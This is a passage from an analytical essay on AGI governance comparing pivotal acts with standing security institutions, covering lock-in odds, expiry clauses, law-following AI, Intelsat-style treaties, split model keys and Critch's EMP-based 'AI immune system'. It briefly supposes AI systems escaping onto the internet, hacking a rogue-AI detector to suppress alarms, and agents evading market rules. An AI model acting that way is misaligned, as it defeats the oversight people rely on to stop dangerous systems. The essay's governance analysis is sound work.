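Lock-in is easier to compare separately from average power. Suppose q, the chance that the group behind the act keeps its power, is 10%. Leaving out the permanent cases, the act then leaves about 12 power-years on average and the institution leaves 20. Suppose also that a group that keeps its power has a 20% chance of making it permanent, while the institution has a 1% chance. The overall chance of lock-in is then 2% for the act and 1% for the institution. In this example, the act leaves less power on average, so someone who worries about the next century should prefer it.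 But it is also twice as likely to leave permanent power, so someone who worries mainly about the very long future should prefer the institution.

### The conditions that decide it

| Condition | The institution leaves more lasting power if | The act leaves more lasting power if |
|---|---|---|
| How long the danger lasts | The act ends it, but the institution stays open | It lasts for decades and the group has to keep enforcing |
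| Who holds the capability | Rivals soon catch up with the group | The group alone has it |
| How much coercion defence needs | Defence requires watching and restraining everyone | Patches, filters and a few inspections are enough |
| Whether people can refuse orders | Machines do the institution's work | The institution needs willing staff and the group doesn't |
| Whether an exit rule binds | It binds the group but not the institution | It binds the institution but not the group |

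These conditions aren't independent. An act that stops every other AGI project requires a large lead, so the group that carries it out will nearly always start as the only one with that capability and need few human staff. An institution can start that way too, but several governments with similar AI could also found one together.

The institution's lasting power depends most on how much coercion it needs. If AI made proven software cheap and good air filters common, the institution might need 0.1 of full power instead of 0.4. The one-time act would then leave more lasting power, unless the group that carried it out was almost certain to step down. If anybody with a home computer could build a catastrophic AI, the institution would have to watch everyone. But a one-time act would hardly work in that case, because the group would have to destroy every computer and keep people from building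 more.

### Expiry dates and divided control

An expiry date limits a security body's power only to the extent that the people who vote on renewal are independent of it, as the American record with emergencies and surveillance powers suggests. If the body needs renewal every three years and voters refuse 10% of the time, it has a 35% chance of surviving thirty years. If it can frighten or mislead the voters until they refuse only 1% of the time, its chance rises to 90%.

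A stronger version would run the enforcement systems on Buterin's chips, which stop working without weekly authorisation. The systems would then shut down when the authorisations ended, without anyone having to overpower them. The holder could defeat this by making chips without the lock, and a group that had just destroyed everyone else's chip factories would be unusually well placed to do so. The mechanism also creates a safety risk, because a political dispute over renewal could switch off the defences while the danger remained.

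When control is divided, several people have to agree before it can be misused. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests requiring several parties to authorise the use of autonomous weapons and limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command. These safeguards could fail if the parties colluded or if a single political movement captured all of them. A laboratory planning a pivotal act could also give several governments a share of control in advance, but governments that accepted would have joined the plan, so the act would no longer be that of a single group.

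Anyone who wants such rules has to write them early. Forethought expects a government to design its own AI project in response to a crisis, which would make it more likely to use an existing template. It therefore wants someone to prepare a template with sunset clauses and outside audits. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models. She also wants leaders to plan from the start how they would use a decisive advantage without violence or taking away other countries' sovereignty. She calls this "a very fine needle to thread" and accepts that it may be impossible.

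### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI systems replace soldiers and officials, they could be designed to refuse unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes this for AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to whoever gives them orders and obey the law only when breaking it would get that person into trouble. Human officials have their own reasons to hesitate, including conscience and the fear of prison. Forethought points out that several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024.

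*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the proposal to the ordinary law on agents and employers, under which people who act for others must still obey the law. O'Keefe and his co-authors illustrate what might happen if AIs had no such duty. A prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI warden does the same, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the AI is not a legal person and the state may be immune.

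Law-following AI looks more technically feasible than it once did. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that GPT-3.5 earned at best a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But a system that knows the law may not obey it, and developers don't yet know how to make an AI system reliably do what they intend. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that laws written for people may not cover what superhuman systems can do. Many AI agents might, for example, learn to get around rules meant to stop people from manipulating financial markets. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt by itself.

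Several people could defeat the safeguard without changing the AI. The American president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and their co-authors leave open whether a law-following AI may reject one. They suggest that an AI could instead follow its prediction of how a court would rule, but many rules that bind the executive never reach a court. Relying on courts also creates a risk that one judge's ruling might change the behaviour of every government AI at once. They propose sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

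Developers can also retrain a model, and governments can press them to. In February 2026 Anthropic refused an ultimatum from the US Department of War. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark praised the refusal but said that basic rights should not depend on a company's internal policy, and called on lawmakers to limit autonomous weapons and mass surveillance by law. A legislature can repeal such a law, but has to do so in public.

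Law-following AI would affect a pivotal act and an institution differently. Burning other people's chips is a crime almost everywhere, so a law-following system would refuse to help a private laboratory do it. The laboratory would have to build a system that would break the law, and would still have that system afterwards. An institution with a legal mandate could use law-following AI from the start. This wouldn't protect against a law that made the institution permanent, because the AI would obey that law too. But if the mandate had an expiry date, the AI would stop enforcing the mandate when it expired, so law-following AI and expiry dates would limit lasting power much better together than separately.

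### Interim treaties on the model of Intelsat

Countries can also start with a temporary agreement and promise to negotiate a permanent one later. This worked for Intelsat, the international organisation that built and ran the first global network of communications satellites, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules prevented its share from falling below 50.5%. Important decisions needed a further 12.5%, so the United States could not make them without some allied support.

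In return for this early dominance, the United States promised to renegotiate. Its negotiators tried to prolong the interim phase, but talks began in 1969 and the definitive agreements took effect in 1973. The agreements capped the American share of the votes at 40% and ended the management role of COMSAT, the American company that had run the system.

The United States, though dominant, gave up some of its control on the terms it had accepted. But everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Americans were giving up influence they thought they would lose anyway. They also needed other countries to allow ground stations and reserve radio frequencies. Forethought warns that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if its dominance in AI grows over time. A group that carried out a successful pivotal act would also have a growing lead, because the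 act would be designed to produce one.

Intelsat also could not forbid alternatives. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables took much of its business, and its members privatised it in 2001. A security body whose job is to prevent rival AI projects would not lose its position to competitors in this way.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model in a draft treaty. Nine founding countries would build AGI together, and definitive arrangements would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and the other eight founders 15% between them. Amending the treaty would take two-thirds of the votes, so the United States alone could block any amendment. A government that liked the interim terms could drag out the talks unless those terms ended automatically at the deadline.

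MacAskill and Hadshar defend interim terms by arguing that designing a world government is very hard and that people will do it better later, with AGI's help. That seems right, but the same AGI could help the governments already in charge stay in power.

An interim treaty also requires its members to trust one another's AI agents. *Law-Following AI 3* points out that states and companies can act only through agents. If a country can't show that its AI agents will carry out an agreement, other countries will hesitate to sign it. Law-following AI might solve this problem if the treaty counted as law for every member's systems and all the members could inspect those systems.

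### Giving up a capability that nobody held alone

The draft treaty includes measures against an American takeover of the project. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the AI model and give each founder a part, so that at least six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt it.

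Splitting the model could make its destruction easier to verify than the deletion of an AI held by a single laboratory. If no country ever had the whole model, any four founders could make it unusable by destroying their parts, since using it takes six parts and only five would remain. Each of the four would need to trust only the other three.

This fails if somebody copies the complete model while it is running, which is easiest for whoever controls the building. Six founders could also decrypt it in secret, and the staff could train a replacement if they had enough chips. Verified destruction therefore also requires control over chips, which somebody has to maintain after the model is gone. Splitting the model comes too late for a laboratory that built its AI alone, because the laboratory has already had the whole model.

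### Why intending an act may be harmful

Critch argues that a laboratory planning to shut down its rivals by force as a pivotal act makes the world more dangerous even before it acts. Employees leave and talk, so rivals learn of the plan and fear for their property and even their physical safety. They also see that whoever can carry out such an act first will control what happens next. Both concerns push them to work faster and take greater risks.

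Critch expects the plan to damage the laboratory too. It would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and they might distrust each other as the team grew. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he imagines a chief executive wondering whether such employees will slip out with a thumb drive and use the AI against the company. Once the team had a powerful system, its members would feel pressure to use it before somebody stopped them.

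Critch offers no data for these predictions, but they bear directly on q. Hiring people willing to overrule everyone else makes it less likely that they will hand power back. Secrecy would also keep outsiders from preparing ways to hold them to a promise. A planned security institution could cause fear too, particularly in countries that expected to be its targets. But governments can negotiate an institution openly and offer the frightened countries a share in running it, which a laboratory planning a surprise attack can't do.

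Critch also denies that a laboratory would have to act alone. Before it built AGI, it would probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it could demonstrate to neutral and influential outsiders who could then help bring in regulation. One commenter described this as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an all-powerful AI alone would need no political support, and someone who already ruled the world would need no AI, but any realistic plan needs some of both. If that is right, each government that joins a plan reduces how powerful the AI has to be, and so how much power is left over afterwards.

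### Emergency powers in public hands

Critch thinks humanity should have ways of destroying AI hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or a country is building one recklessly. His example is a non-nuclear weapon that disables electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. He objects only to AI developers planning to build it themselves.

A public body that used a pulse weapon would leave less power behind than a laboratory that used a general AI system. The weapon can wreck a data centre but can't be used to plan a coup or run an economy, whereas the AI system might do both. A public body can also have a budget, a legal mandate and leaders whom a legislature can dismiss. If the body held a tenth of full power for a hundred years, it would leave 10 power-years, half as much as the standing body in the starting case.

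But a body that acts only in emergencies still has to exist between them, and somebody has to watch for the next one, so it would be a standing security apparatus with a narrower job. If it could both declare and end emergencies, it could prolong one for decades, as American presidents have done with national emergencies. A better rule would let one authority declare an emergency and require another to confirm it within days, much as the Roman consuls chose a dictator only after the Senate had asked for one. The body's commanders could still defeat the rule by refusing to stand down, especially if their weapons needed no human crews.

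### A pivot that many institutions share

Critch's other design is a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies each make part of a large change. His simplified example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it, but a process if some countries designed the emitters and others installed them on their own territory. Critch thinks a process is safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once, but he admits that it would take a lot of difficult coordination.

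The process divides power while people are building the system, but the finished network is permanent and coercive whoever built it. Yudkowsky asked in the comments how anyone would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another participant asked what an American system would do about a suspected AI in China or Russia, and also worried about false alarms. If the network checked ten thousand data centres every hour and was wrong once in a million checks, it would wrongly shut down data centres about 88 times a year.

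Participants also disagreed about whether anyone could secure such a network against the AI systems it was meant to stop. One said that simple machines with fixed code and very few connections can be almost impossible to hack. Another replied that a detector for rogue AI could not be so simple, because it has to take in information from all over the world and somebody has to keep updating it. An AI that hacked the detector could stop it from raising the alarm, and a person who hacked it could turn off a rival's data centres.

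How much power the network concentrated would depend on who could fire the emitters. If each country controlled only the emitters on its own territory, no small group could black out the world, but a government could shelter a dangerous project by refusing to fire. If a central authority could override that refusal, the network would protect people better, but whoever controlled the override would have about the same power as a laboratory able to burn every GPU.
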